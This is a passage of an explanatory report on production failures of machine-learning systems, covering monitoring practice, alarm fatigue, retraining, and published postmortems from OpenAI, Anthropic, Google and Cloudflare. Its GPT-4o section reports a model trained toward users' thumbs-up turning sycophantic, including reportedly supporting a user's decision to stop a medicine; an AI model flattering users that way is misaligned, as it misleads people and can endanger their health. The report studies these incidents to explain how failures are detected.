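These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists separately, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must still monitor their devices under the EU's older Medical Device Regulation. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study with 186,266 retinal photographs, argues that shift detectors could become part of that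 monitoring. It recommends first testing them on shifts that a deployed device has already encountered, which would require manufacturers to share their data.

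## What engineers report and what production records show

Outside medicine, companies rarely have to report how their models perform in use. Most public knowledge of everyday failures therefore comes from engineers who describe their work in papers and interviews, and from a few reviews by companies of their own outages.

### Hidden technical debt

Technical debt is software engineers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make maintenance harder later. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning creates kinds of debt that are hard to see in the code.

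One kind is entanglement, where how a model uses one input depends on all the others. Suppose a linear spam score gives 2 points for a shortened link and 3 for an unknown sender. Unknown senders account for 60% of messages with such a link and 20% of the rest. If engineers drop the sender feature and refit the model to the same target, the link's weight rises from 2 to 2 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 3.2, because the link now partly stands in for the sender. The baseline score for every message also rises from 0 to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A message with a link from a known contact therefore scores 3.8 points instead of 2, even though the engineers didn't change the link feature.

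Another kind comes from undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. For example, a security team might scan attachments only in messages that a spam filter gives a spam probability above 0.8. If a more accurate filter reduces the share of mail above that level from 10% to 6%, the team would scan 40% fewer messages, even though the filter's own tests would show an improvement.

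Sculley and colleagues summed up entanglement as "changing anything changes everything". They based this on experience and did not measure how often a change in one place caused a failure in another. Taken literally, it is an exaggeration, since dropping an input that the model ignores changes nothing. But a weaker version has support from Yan and colleagues' experiment, in which new random numbers at the start of training were enough to cause negative flips.

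Engineers at other companies describe similar dependencies. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. In two of the groups, participants described decision thresholds that became outdated when a model improved. A bank employee estimated that the bank had about a hundred decision rules for every model. At a financial technology company, rules acted on one model's output and passed the result to another model, whose output fed further rules.

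One way to remove dependencies between models is to merge them. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed a manager of autonomous-vehicle engineers whose company was merging small models into larger ones for this reason. However, a merged model has fewer intermediate outputs to inspect when something goes wrong.

### What teams monitor

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers in 2021 and 2022, six each from small, medium-sized and large companies. They recruited them through their own contacts and online groups, mostly for people who run machine-learning systems, so the sample probably overrepresents engineers with a special interest in the subject. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that the main themes had emerged by the 16th interview.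 More interviews with similar people would probably have added little, but this doesn't show how common each practice is. Newer interview studies are no larger; *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), for example, draws on 13 practitioners, all in Europe.

Leest and colleagues' focus groups have a similar weakness. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not check it against dashboards, alert settings or incident tickets. The table shows how many groups reported measuring each part of their system:

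| What the team measures | Example | Groups, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Share of cases the model flags | 6 |
| Inputs as the model receives them | Share of missing values | 5 |
| Actions based on the predictions | Share of cases in which the system intervenes | 4 |
| Outcomes | Share of visitors who buy something | 4 |
| Operation of the model | Response time | 3 |
| Source data | Number of rows | 2 |

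Teams often monitor a model's predictions because a fault almost anywhere upstream can affect them. One e-commerce team expected its model to flag about 5% of cases and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. Data problems were the most common kind of failure in six of the seven groups, yet only two groups systematically measured the quality of their source data, which another team often owned.

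Outcomes are closer to what the company cares about, but the system's own actions can hide what would have happened without them, as treating a patient does. Two groups had teams that did not act on the predictions for a small share of cases, so they could see those outcomes. In two other groups, regulations or the risk of losses ruled this out.

Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or tools they had built themselves. That figure is weak evidence of how many models run unmonitored, because tools built in-house may work well.

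Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 100 academic publications and 36 sources such as company blogs and white papers. They found that methods for monitoring performance and drift were much more mature than those for monitoring responsible use, including fairness. The literature often overlooked practitioners' difficulties, and there were few automated tools that users could adapt to their own systems. These findings describe what people write about, which may differ from what they do.

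### Why engineers ignore alarms

The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed commonly placed alerts on every input and output. Simple checks catch obvious errors, such as a negative age or a missing column. To detect subtler changes, engineers measure the distance between each feature's old and new distributions and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. An engineer at a cloud computing company said the infrastructure for this was easy to build, but nobody knew where to set the thresholds.

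With many inputs, even a good threshold produces a lot of false alarms. If a team checks 100 inputs once a day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the team gets one false alarm a day on average. If a real fault occurs once a month and sets off one alarm, about 30 out of 31 alarms are false, so an engineer who dismisses every alarm is usually right but misses every fault.

Frequent false alarms predictably lead engineers to ignore or silence alerts, a habit called alarm fatigue. An engineer who worked on recommender systems told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could recall only one in years that had been worth getting up for at night. At an advertising company, new engineers found their first week or two on call so frightening that the company paired them with an experienced colleague. The company also built a tool that tracks which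 alerts engineers act on, to help reduce the rest. Removing those alerts could backfire if one that people usually ignore is also the only warning of a rare but serious fault.

Teams can also reduce false alarms by combining signals. A financial technology team in Leest and colleagues' study treats a change as important only if several measurements shift together, for example if a feature has more missing values and the predictions change too. Suppose the team in the example above also requires an alarm from a check on the predictions, and that this check has a false-alarm rate of 1% a day. If the checks are independent, false alarms fall from one a day to about one every 100 days. However, the team will miss faults that make individual predictions worse without changing their overall distribution.

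Labels can show whether a model is really doing worse, but they often arrive late. An engineer at a finance company waited at least two weeks for them and saw little use in drift metrics, except for explaining a fall in performance afterwards. Another, who worked on language models, had spent two to three years building a process for people to label live data. Four of the 18 engineers mentioned formal minimum standards for their pipelines, such as 95% accuracy. Such a standard defines failure clearly, but a team whose labels take two weeks to arrive can't use it to detect a failure until two weeks after it happens.

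Some failures are discovered because people complain. Participants in the focus groups described colleagues as their monitoring tool and mentioned angry phone calls. Relying on complaints is slow and works only if someone notices the fault, but a person who knows the business can recognise a wrong answer that no automatic check was designed to catch.

### How teams choose a retraining schedule

None of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed reported a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain. Their intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and they mostly chose whatever was convenient. One team's retraining took three to four hours, so they started each run as soon as the last one finished. A cybersecurity company retrained every day because a single daily job was simple to run and no model could be out of date for long.

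This may be less wasteful than it sounds, because under the square-root formula for retraining costs, a roughly right interval is good enough. But the formula assumes that the new data are sound, and frequent retraining gives engineers less time to notice bad data.

Late labels can corrupt training data without causing an obvious error. One engineer described a bug in which the training process ignored this delay. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter every night and treats every message that nobody has reported as legitimate. If users will eventually report 5% of the mail as spam, but a fifth of those reports arrive after the nightly run, then 1% of the training messages are spam labelled as legitimate. The same problem affects advertising. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, cites a finding from Twitter's advertising team that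 most clicks came within five minutes of an ad's appearance but some came hours later. If a model is trained before the late clicks arrive, those ads are wrongly labelled as not clicked.

Most of the engineers who discussed gradual drift were not worried about it, because they retrained so often. One who worked for a website builder couldn't think of a time it had caused a problem. The engineers were more concerned about sudden changes caused by missing or corrupted data. This is evidence that frequent retraining can make gradual drift manageable, but it comes from companies that could retrain freely. A hospital that waits months for outcomes, or a manufacturer that needs approval for changes, can't retrain as freely.

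Retraining the model may also not be enough. One team had converted a continuous feature into categories, and the category boundaries became useless as the data changed. Another had to keep updating the vocabulary its language models relied on. The boundaries and the vocabulary were both derived from old data, and retraining only the model would not have updated them.

Retraining on a temporary change can make a model perform worse. The financial technology team told Leest and colleagues that its model sometimes adapted to a passing event, then performed badly once the event ended.

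### Releasing a change and taking it back

Ten of the 18 engineers described a staged rollout, in which a company releases a new model to a small share of users first, often about 1%, and then to more. Some companies begin with a shadow stage, where the new model makes predictions on live data but users don't see them. This lets a company safely compare two models on the same cases, but it can't properly test a recommender system, because users can't click on recommendations they don't see.

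Releasing features carefully takes time. A manager at an advertising company said that trying out a new feature took more than three months. By then, users' behaviour might have changed enough that the feature no longer made sense. About 40% to 50% of ideas reached a first launch, and the company then dropped about half of those, so roughly 20% to 25% survived.

If a release goes wrong, engineers can roll back to an older model, switch to a simpler one, or add a rule that blocks the bad output. A customer-service chatbot at a financial technology company sometimes suggested opening hours it had no access to, so engineers filtered out any suggested reply that contained a time. This was faster and more dependable than retraining the model to fix the problem. But each rule is another component to maintain, and this one could block correct replies if the company later gives the chatbot access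 to the real opening hours.

### Explaining an alarm with knowledge of the surrounding system

An alarm that a feature has changed doesn't tell an engineer what to do. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, illustrate this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a shopping site. The number of pages that younger users visit suddenly drops, and a drift detector raises an alarm. There are at least three possible explanations:

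| Cause | Evidence outside the model | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers temporarily changes the mix of visitors | The campaign is in the marketing calendar, and the data are up to date | Wait |
| A competitor's sale changes how younger users behave | The data are up to date, and there is news of the sale | Retrain |
| A change in the data format corrupts the input | Tables are out of date, or the pipeline's logs contain errors | Repair the pipeline |

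The drift statistic could be the same in all three cases. Retraining would be a mistake in the first case and would train the model on corrupted data in the third.

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues therefore propose that monitors should include information about the system around the model. They reviewed 94 studies and classified this information by which part of the system it concerns, what it describes about that part, and how formal the record is. The record might be an informal note that sales always rise before a holiday, or a formal graph of which tables each feature depends on, so that software can trace an alarm to its source.

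The focus groups show why this could help. One team spent two weeks tracing an increase in false positives to a changed setting in the software that collected its source data. The team recorded the versions of its settings but hadn't linked those records to its alarms. When another team's sample shrank, the team used a graph of its data transformations to quickly find the filter responsible. Only two of the seven groups used such graphs, which their pipeline software generated automatically.

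Comparing groups of customers can also help narrow down the cause. A national holiday should affect customers in one country, whereas a broken pipeline may affect everyone. The team with the two-week investigation once saw predictions change across all its customer groups, though in different ways, and took this as an early sign of an internal fault, which turned out to be a failure in an upstream system.

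None of the participants had implemented the more ambitious methods in the research literature, such as causal graphs of the features or statistical models of expected events. They mostly asked a business analyst. It is therefore unclear how much better the methods would work than asking an analyst, and neither study measured whether these methods make diagnosis faster. The two studies also aren't independent, because they have the same lead author and the second organised its focus groups around categories from the first.

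### Google's review of its outages

Incident records include failures that engineers don't find interesting enough to mention in interviews. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages in one of Google's oldest and largest machine-learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. It classifies each outage by whether it had to do with machine learning and whether it had to do with distributed computing, in which many machines coordinate their work. Most of the outages were not mainly about machine learning.

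According to the Stanford notes, 60 of the 96 outages in the review (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typical causes were scheduler mistakes and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer (McGlohon, 2021), gives different figures for the same review, with 30% of the outages inherent to machine learning and 40% inherent to distributed systems. If both are shares of all the outages, at least 30% belonged to neither category. The 30% for machine learning is lower than the 37.5% implied by the Stanford notes, perhaps because "inherent to" is a stricter standard than "directly related to".

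The boundary matters because many faults could fall on either side. Joining two tables incorrectly is an ordinary software error, but it may give the model the wrong features and lead to bad predictions. A reliability engineer might blame the program, while a data scientist might call it training-serving skew. Papasian and Underwood worked at Google and chose the categories themselves, so another team might have found a different share.

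An ordinary software fault can also look like drift. If a scheduler stops launching training jobs, the old model stays in service and its predictions gradually get worse. A drift detector might correctly report that the data no longer resemble the training set, but the engineers need to repair the scheduler. McGlohon advises making such failures obvious, for example by having people watch quality dashboards. She also recommends testing changes to programs and settings in a separate environment, and checking each new model on labelled data before it goes live.

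She also recommends planning for the backlog after an outage. Suppose a pipeline can process 1.2 days' worth of data per day and stops for two days. Once it restarts, it clears only 0.2 days' worth of backlog per day, so catching up takes ten days. If it could process two days' worth per day, it would catch up in two. Engineers can also process the most important data first, or have the pipeline signal the systems that supply it to slow down.

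The review is good evidence that a company with a large pipeline needs engineers who understand distributed systems as well as machine learning, but weaker evidence about other companies. A small firm that runs one model on a single server has fewer machines to coordinate, and a firm that uses a supplier's language model has no control over how the supplier trains it. The Stanford notes include a prediction that the share of failures specific to machine learning will grow as tools for running these systems improve, but no data to support it.

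The share of faults due to machine learning may also have been higher than the outage records show, because people can only record faults they notice, and a slight loss of accuracy is easier to miss than a crashed server. In another talk, Underwood (2021) warned that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public". An e-commerce team told Leest and colleagues that a filter had removed a quarter of its data for several months before anyone noticed. The autonomous-vehicle manager whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed recalled a change that had reversed the correct answers in some training data. A colleague happened to spot it while reading the code. Otherwise, the manager said, it would have slightly reduced accuracy and been almost impossible to find.

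## Incident reports from language-model services

A chatbot can get worse in ways its developers never thought to measure, such as flattering users or losing track of why it began a task, whereas a spam filter is either right or wrong about each message. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several postmortems of such incidents in their own services, describing interactions between components that outsiders would otherwise not know about.

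### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Each update involved reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, several reward signals scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and tested that model again before launch.

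The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, including an added reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a bad business plan, and training compares an honest answer with a flattering one. The main signal gives the honest answer 8 points and the flattering one 6, while users' thumbs give them 5 and 9. The total reward is a weighted average:

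| Version | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs count for 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Thumbs count for 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Thumbs count for 20%, and users like the flattering answer more (10 instead of 9) | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Both changes | 7.1 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one only when both changes are made, and training then begins to favour it. OpenAI didn't publish figures for how much each of its real changes contributed.

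The combined model did well in offline evaluations, which use stored questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage, so it shared the new reward's weakness of treating users' immediate approval as a sign of quality.

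Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they didn't specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because the signals from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it's hard to judge how many good updates it would have blocked by giving such doubts more weight.

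The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. One person said on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

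Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would let volunteers try some updates early, publish the known limitations of smaller updates, and block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability even if A/B tests looked good.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI disclosed in its safety document that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of the company's measures. The average score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2. But Infobae reports that OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results on flattery, so readers could not tell how well the update had reduced it.

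### Claude, August and September 2025

The GPT-4o update changed the model itself, whereas the three faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) were all in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. That infrastructure uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

The first fault was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

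Some users were affected much more than the average user because routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first. Suppose 16% of messages go to the wrong server and everyone sends 20. If the router chose a server independently for each message, 97% of users would have at least one message misrouted, but most of their messages would go to the right server. If it never switched servers, 16% of users would have every message misrouted and the rest would have none. Anthropic's routing was between these extremes. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

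The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. It arose as follows:

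1. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token. It discards the least likely ones, then picks at random from the rest. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most probable token.
2. Claude calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Different parts of the program could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. For example, one part might record the highest probability as 0.4012 while another rounded it to 0.4004 and concluded that no token reached the maximum.
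3. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the top token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero and added a workaround.
4. In late August 2025, they released a rewrite that dealt with the mismatch in precision. The workaround no longer seemed necessary, so they removed it.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, Claude used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

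The engineers had correctly diagnosed the first problem, and their rewrite fixed it. The new failure came from removing code that had a second effect nobody knew about. This failure was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes a line of code with a syntax error, it may correct the error after running the program and still pass the benchmark, though a user would find the session slower and clumsier. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the failures people were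 describing.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late August. Engineers rolled back the change behind the second fault on 2 September and deployed a fix for the routing error on the 4th, although the fix didn't reach every cloud platform until the 18th. They rolled back the change behind the third fault on Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and on Opus 3 on the 12th. They never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

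Anthropic's public account grew over the same weeks. It first acknowledged a problem with Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, described this as a botched upgrade. On 9 September the company reported two more faults and said the longer one had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). It published the 16% peak and the 30% figure for Claude Code users in its postmortem on 17 September. A customer who had relied on the 9 September statement would probably have underestimated the chance of being affected.

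After the incident, Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and accepted a small loss of speed. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also planned to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. The last measure is most relevant to the routing error, because a test on a correctly configured server would not have detected it.

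### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic had another series of overlapping faults, this time in Claude Code. This software sends the user's requests to Claude, along with instructions and the earlier conversation, and carries out the actions Claude chooses, such as editing a file. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software. The models and the API were unaffected.

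In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed by lowering the default effort setting from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, perhaps because they were satisfied or never noticed the setting. The company restored the higher default on 7 April.

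The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to an old session. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request, and a cache stores the parts Claude has already processed, which makes back-to-back requests cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy is gone and Claude has to process the whole conversation again. Engineers decided to delete Claude's old reasoning at that point so there would be less to process.

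After a session had been idle for an hour, the program should have deleted old reasoning once. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. For example, Claude might decide to keep an old function because another program depends on it. A few turns later, the reason for keeping the function is gone, so Claude may delete it. To users, the model seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also left the conversation out of step with the cache. Anthropic believes this made people reach their usage limits faster, so a change designed to reduce costs probably increased them for these users.

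This fault got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the servers queue messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When they later reran their automated code reviewer on the faulty change with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

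The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in its final response unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it on 16 April together with the new Opus 4.7, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

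A 3% drop is easy to miss. If a model solves 80% of tasks and a change reduces this to 77%, a test with 500 tasks for each version has a standard error of about 2.6 points on the difference. It would take about 1,500 tasks per version for a 3-point drop to be twice the standard error, though fewer might be enough if both versions attempt the same tasks. Running many evaluations also makes it easy to find a 3% drop by chance. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, but the drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* calls it a 3% drop in quality, which is too broad for a result from one evaluation.

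Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get, which would have made the caching fault easier to notice. It also said it would test every system prompt change on each model separately, and give any change that might reduce quality a waiting period and a more gradual release.

### Why users noticed before the companies did

The three faults in Claude Code began and ended on different dates, so their combined effect kept changing:

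| Dates in 2026 | Faults in effect |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort and lost reasoning |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning |
| 10–15 April | None of the three, for users with the latest version |
| 16–19 April | Length instruction |

Users also encountered different faults. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague who left a session idle over a long lunch break might have had trouble every afternoon from 26 March. If the two had compared notes, Claude would have seemed simply inconsistent. Engineers looking for a single cause would have found counterexamples to every explanation, because no one change accounted for all the complaints.

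An overall complaint rate can hide even a single fault. Suppose users complain about 1% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would have risen only from 1% to 1.15%, which could easily be ordinary variation. When the error affected 16% of requests, the rate would have been about 4%. By sorting complaints by server, engineers could have compared 1% with 20% from the start. In 2025, Anthropic saw negative reports spike on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

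Users also reported details that the companies' tests did not cover, such as a session becoming forgetful after a break. Anthropic says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples allowed it to find the Claude Code faults. But its staff had been slow to accept that there was a problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were based on real problems.

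Not every complaint was necessarily accurate. The most detailed came from Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. InfoQ says these symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic found. But Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that she dated the decline in reasoning to the start of the year, about two months before the first of the three changes. Either there was another cause or part of the decline was an artefact of how she measured it. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that the program had begun to show less of Claude's reasoning without changing how the model worked, and this may have affected what she could measure.

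Other evidence of a decline was weaker. Techzine cites a researcher who noted that some widely shared benchmark results came from different sets of tests and showed only small differences where the tests overlapped. Nolan mentions a security company's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, an older model. That one-percentage-point difference is almost no evidence of what happened in March and April.

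### Later investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI received a similar flood of complaints about Codex, its programming tool, after it released a new model on 15 September 2025. Neither staff use nor the main product metrics showed a problem. To investigate, the Codex team moved all of OpenAI's staff to the setup that customers used, removed more than 60 optional settings, and linked each user's report to the hardware that had handled the request (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

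The team found several small causes and no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team retired it. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each additional summary. More sessions were running long enough to be summarized, so average quality could fall even if the software stayed the same. A bug in how Codex selects tokens made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A few weeks earlier, a wrong setting on Claude's TPU servers had caused much the same symptom.

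OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, a mostly harmless habit with a cause much like that of the GPT-4o incident. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word when they looked into the complaints.

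The cause was a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned such creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did. Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality during training. OpenAI thinks that some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, then became training examples. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it developed the same tendency. A rollback would not have removed the goblin mentions from the training data, so OpenAI filtered the data for later models and instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid mentioning goblins.

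Failures can also appear before a public launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks after failures that the company's tests had missed, then began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

### What outsiders can check

Companies decide which incidents to explain and how much to say. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that a launch had made some multi-agent workflows worse, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*, but the company gave no technical explanation. Published postmortems therefore probably overrepresent faults that many customers noticed.

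Outsiders usually can't verify the causes either, because they have no access to the servers, the training data or most of the code. API audits can show that a model's answers have changed, but not why. They would have missed the Claude Code faults because the API was unaffected.

Anthropic's motives are even harder to check. Many users suspected that it was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and told Nolan that the faults had specific technical causes. Both sides could be partly right. Lower effort and shorter histories do save computing power, and Anthropic openly wanted to reduce delays and costs for users. The sequence of software changes can't show whether it also wanted to reduce its own costs.

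The Codex program that runs on users' computers is an exception, because its code is public. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a fault that was already present when OpenAI published its investigation. As a security measure, Codex deleted certain settings before it ran other programs. Some of those programs then couldn't find their fast mathematical libraries and silently used slow ones. In one test, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. The fault reached users on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 9 January 2026, a day after the developer reported it with a way to reproduce it. OpenAI's investigation had looked into complaints about slowness and found no general increase in delays. The fault may explain some of those complaints, but nobody knows how many, because it affected only certain computer setups.

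User reports also depend on someone noticing the problem. After Anthropic published its Claude Code postmortem, people on Reddit complained that the program sent more tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, than they expected, and that this was visible only in detailed logs. The postmortem doesn't cover this, and the claim remains unverified. InfoQ quoted a user who said that a person working with Claude can spot and correct a drop in quality, but in an automated process the drop may not show until three tasks later.

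## Incident reports from a network operator and a robotaxi fleet

The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic made answers worse but mostly left the services running. In other systems, a fault in the parts around a model can take websites offline or send a car past children boarding a bus. Cloudflare, whose network delivers web pages and blocks attacks for its customers' sites, had such a failure in November 2025. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had two that autumn and winter. Cloudflare published a postmortem, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Waymo also had to answer to two federal agencies, which have released some of the documents.

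### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Every request to a Cloudflare customer's website passes through the company's proxy, a program that checks requests before it forwards them. One module of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to have come from an automated program. Customers can use this score to block bots.

The model reads its list of features from a file. Because attackers change their tactics quickly, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to all its machines. In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions unrelated to the model.

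The program that writes the file gets the feature names by querying a database for a table's columns. The data are spread over many machines, and users query them through a combined table in a database named "default". That table draws on underlying tables in another database, "r0". Until 11:05 UTC, a request for column names returned only those in "default". Engineers then gave users explicit access to the underlying tables as well, so that they could control each user's queries more precisely. The program's query named the table but not the database, so it now returned columns from both databases, and the file filled up with duplicate features.

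The proxy reserves memory for the features in advance, so engineers had limited their number to 200, well above the roughly 60 that the model used. The number of features must have more than tripled to exceed this limit, although Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features. When the newer version of the proxy read the file, the limit check returned an error that the proxy had no code to handle, so it crashed and visitors got an error page.

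This was an interaction failure. The permission change did what the engineers wanted, the query had worked until then, and the limit was there to protect the machines' memory. But the query depended on an assumption about the database that engineers had never written into the query itself, much as the security team in the earlier example depended on a spam score without the filter's owners knowing.

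### Why the outage flickered

The engineers were changing permissions on the database cluster one part at a time. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. Once half the cluster had changed, each file would have had an even chance of being bad, and the network would have switched between working and failing about six times an hour.

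The database change was rolled out in stages, but this didn't limit how much of the network failed, because a bad file from any part of the cluster went to every machine. The staged rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the errors went away and came back. Internal errors don't usually do that, so the engineers suspected that someone was flooding the network with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which doesn't run on Cloudflare's own infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence.

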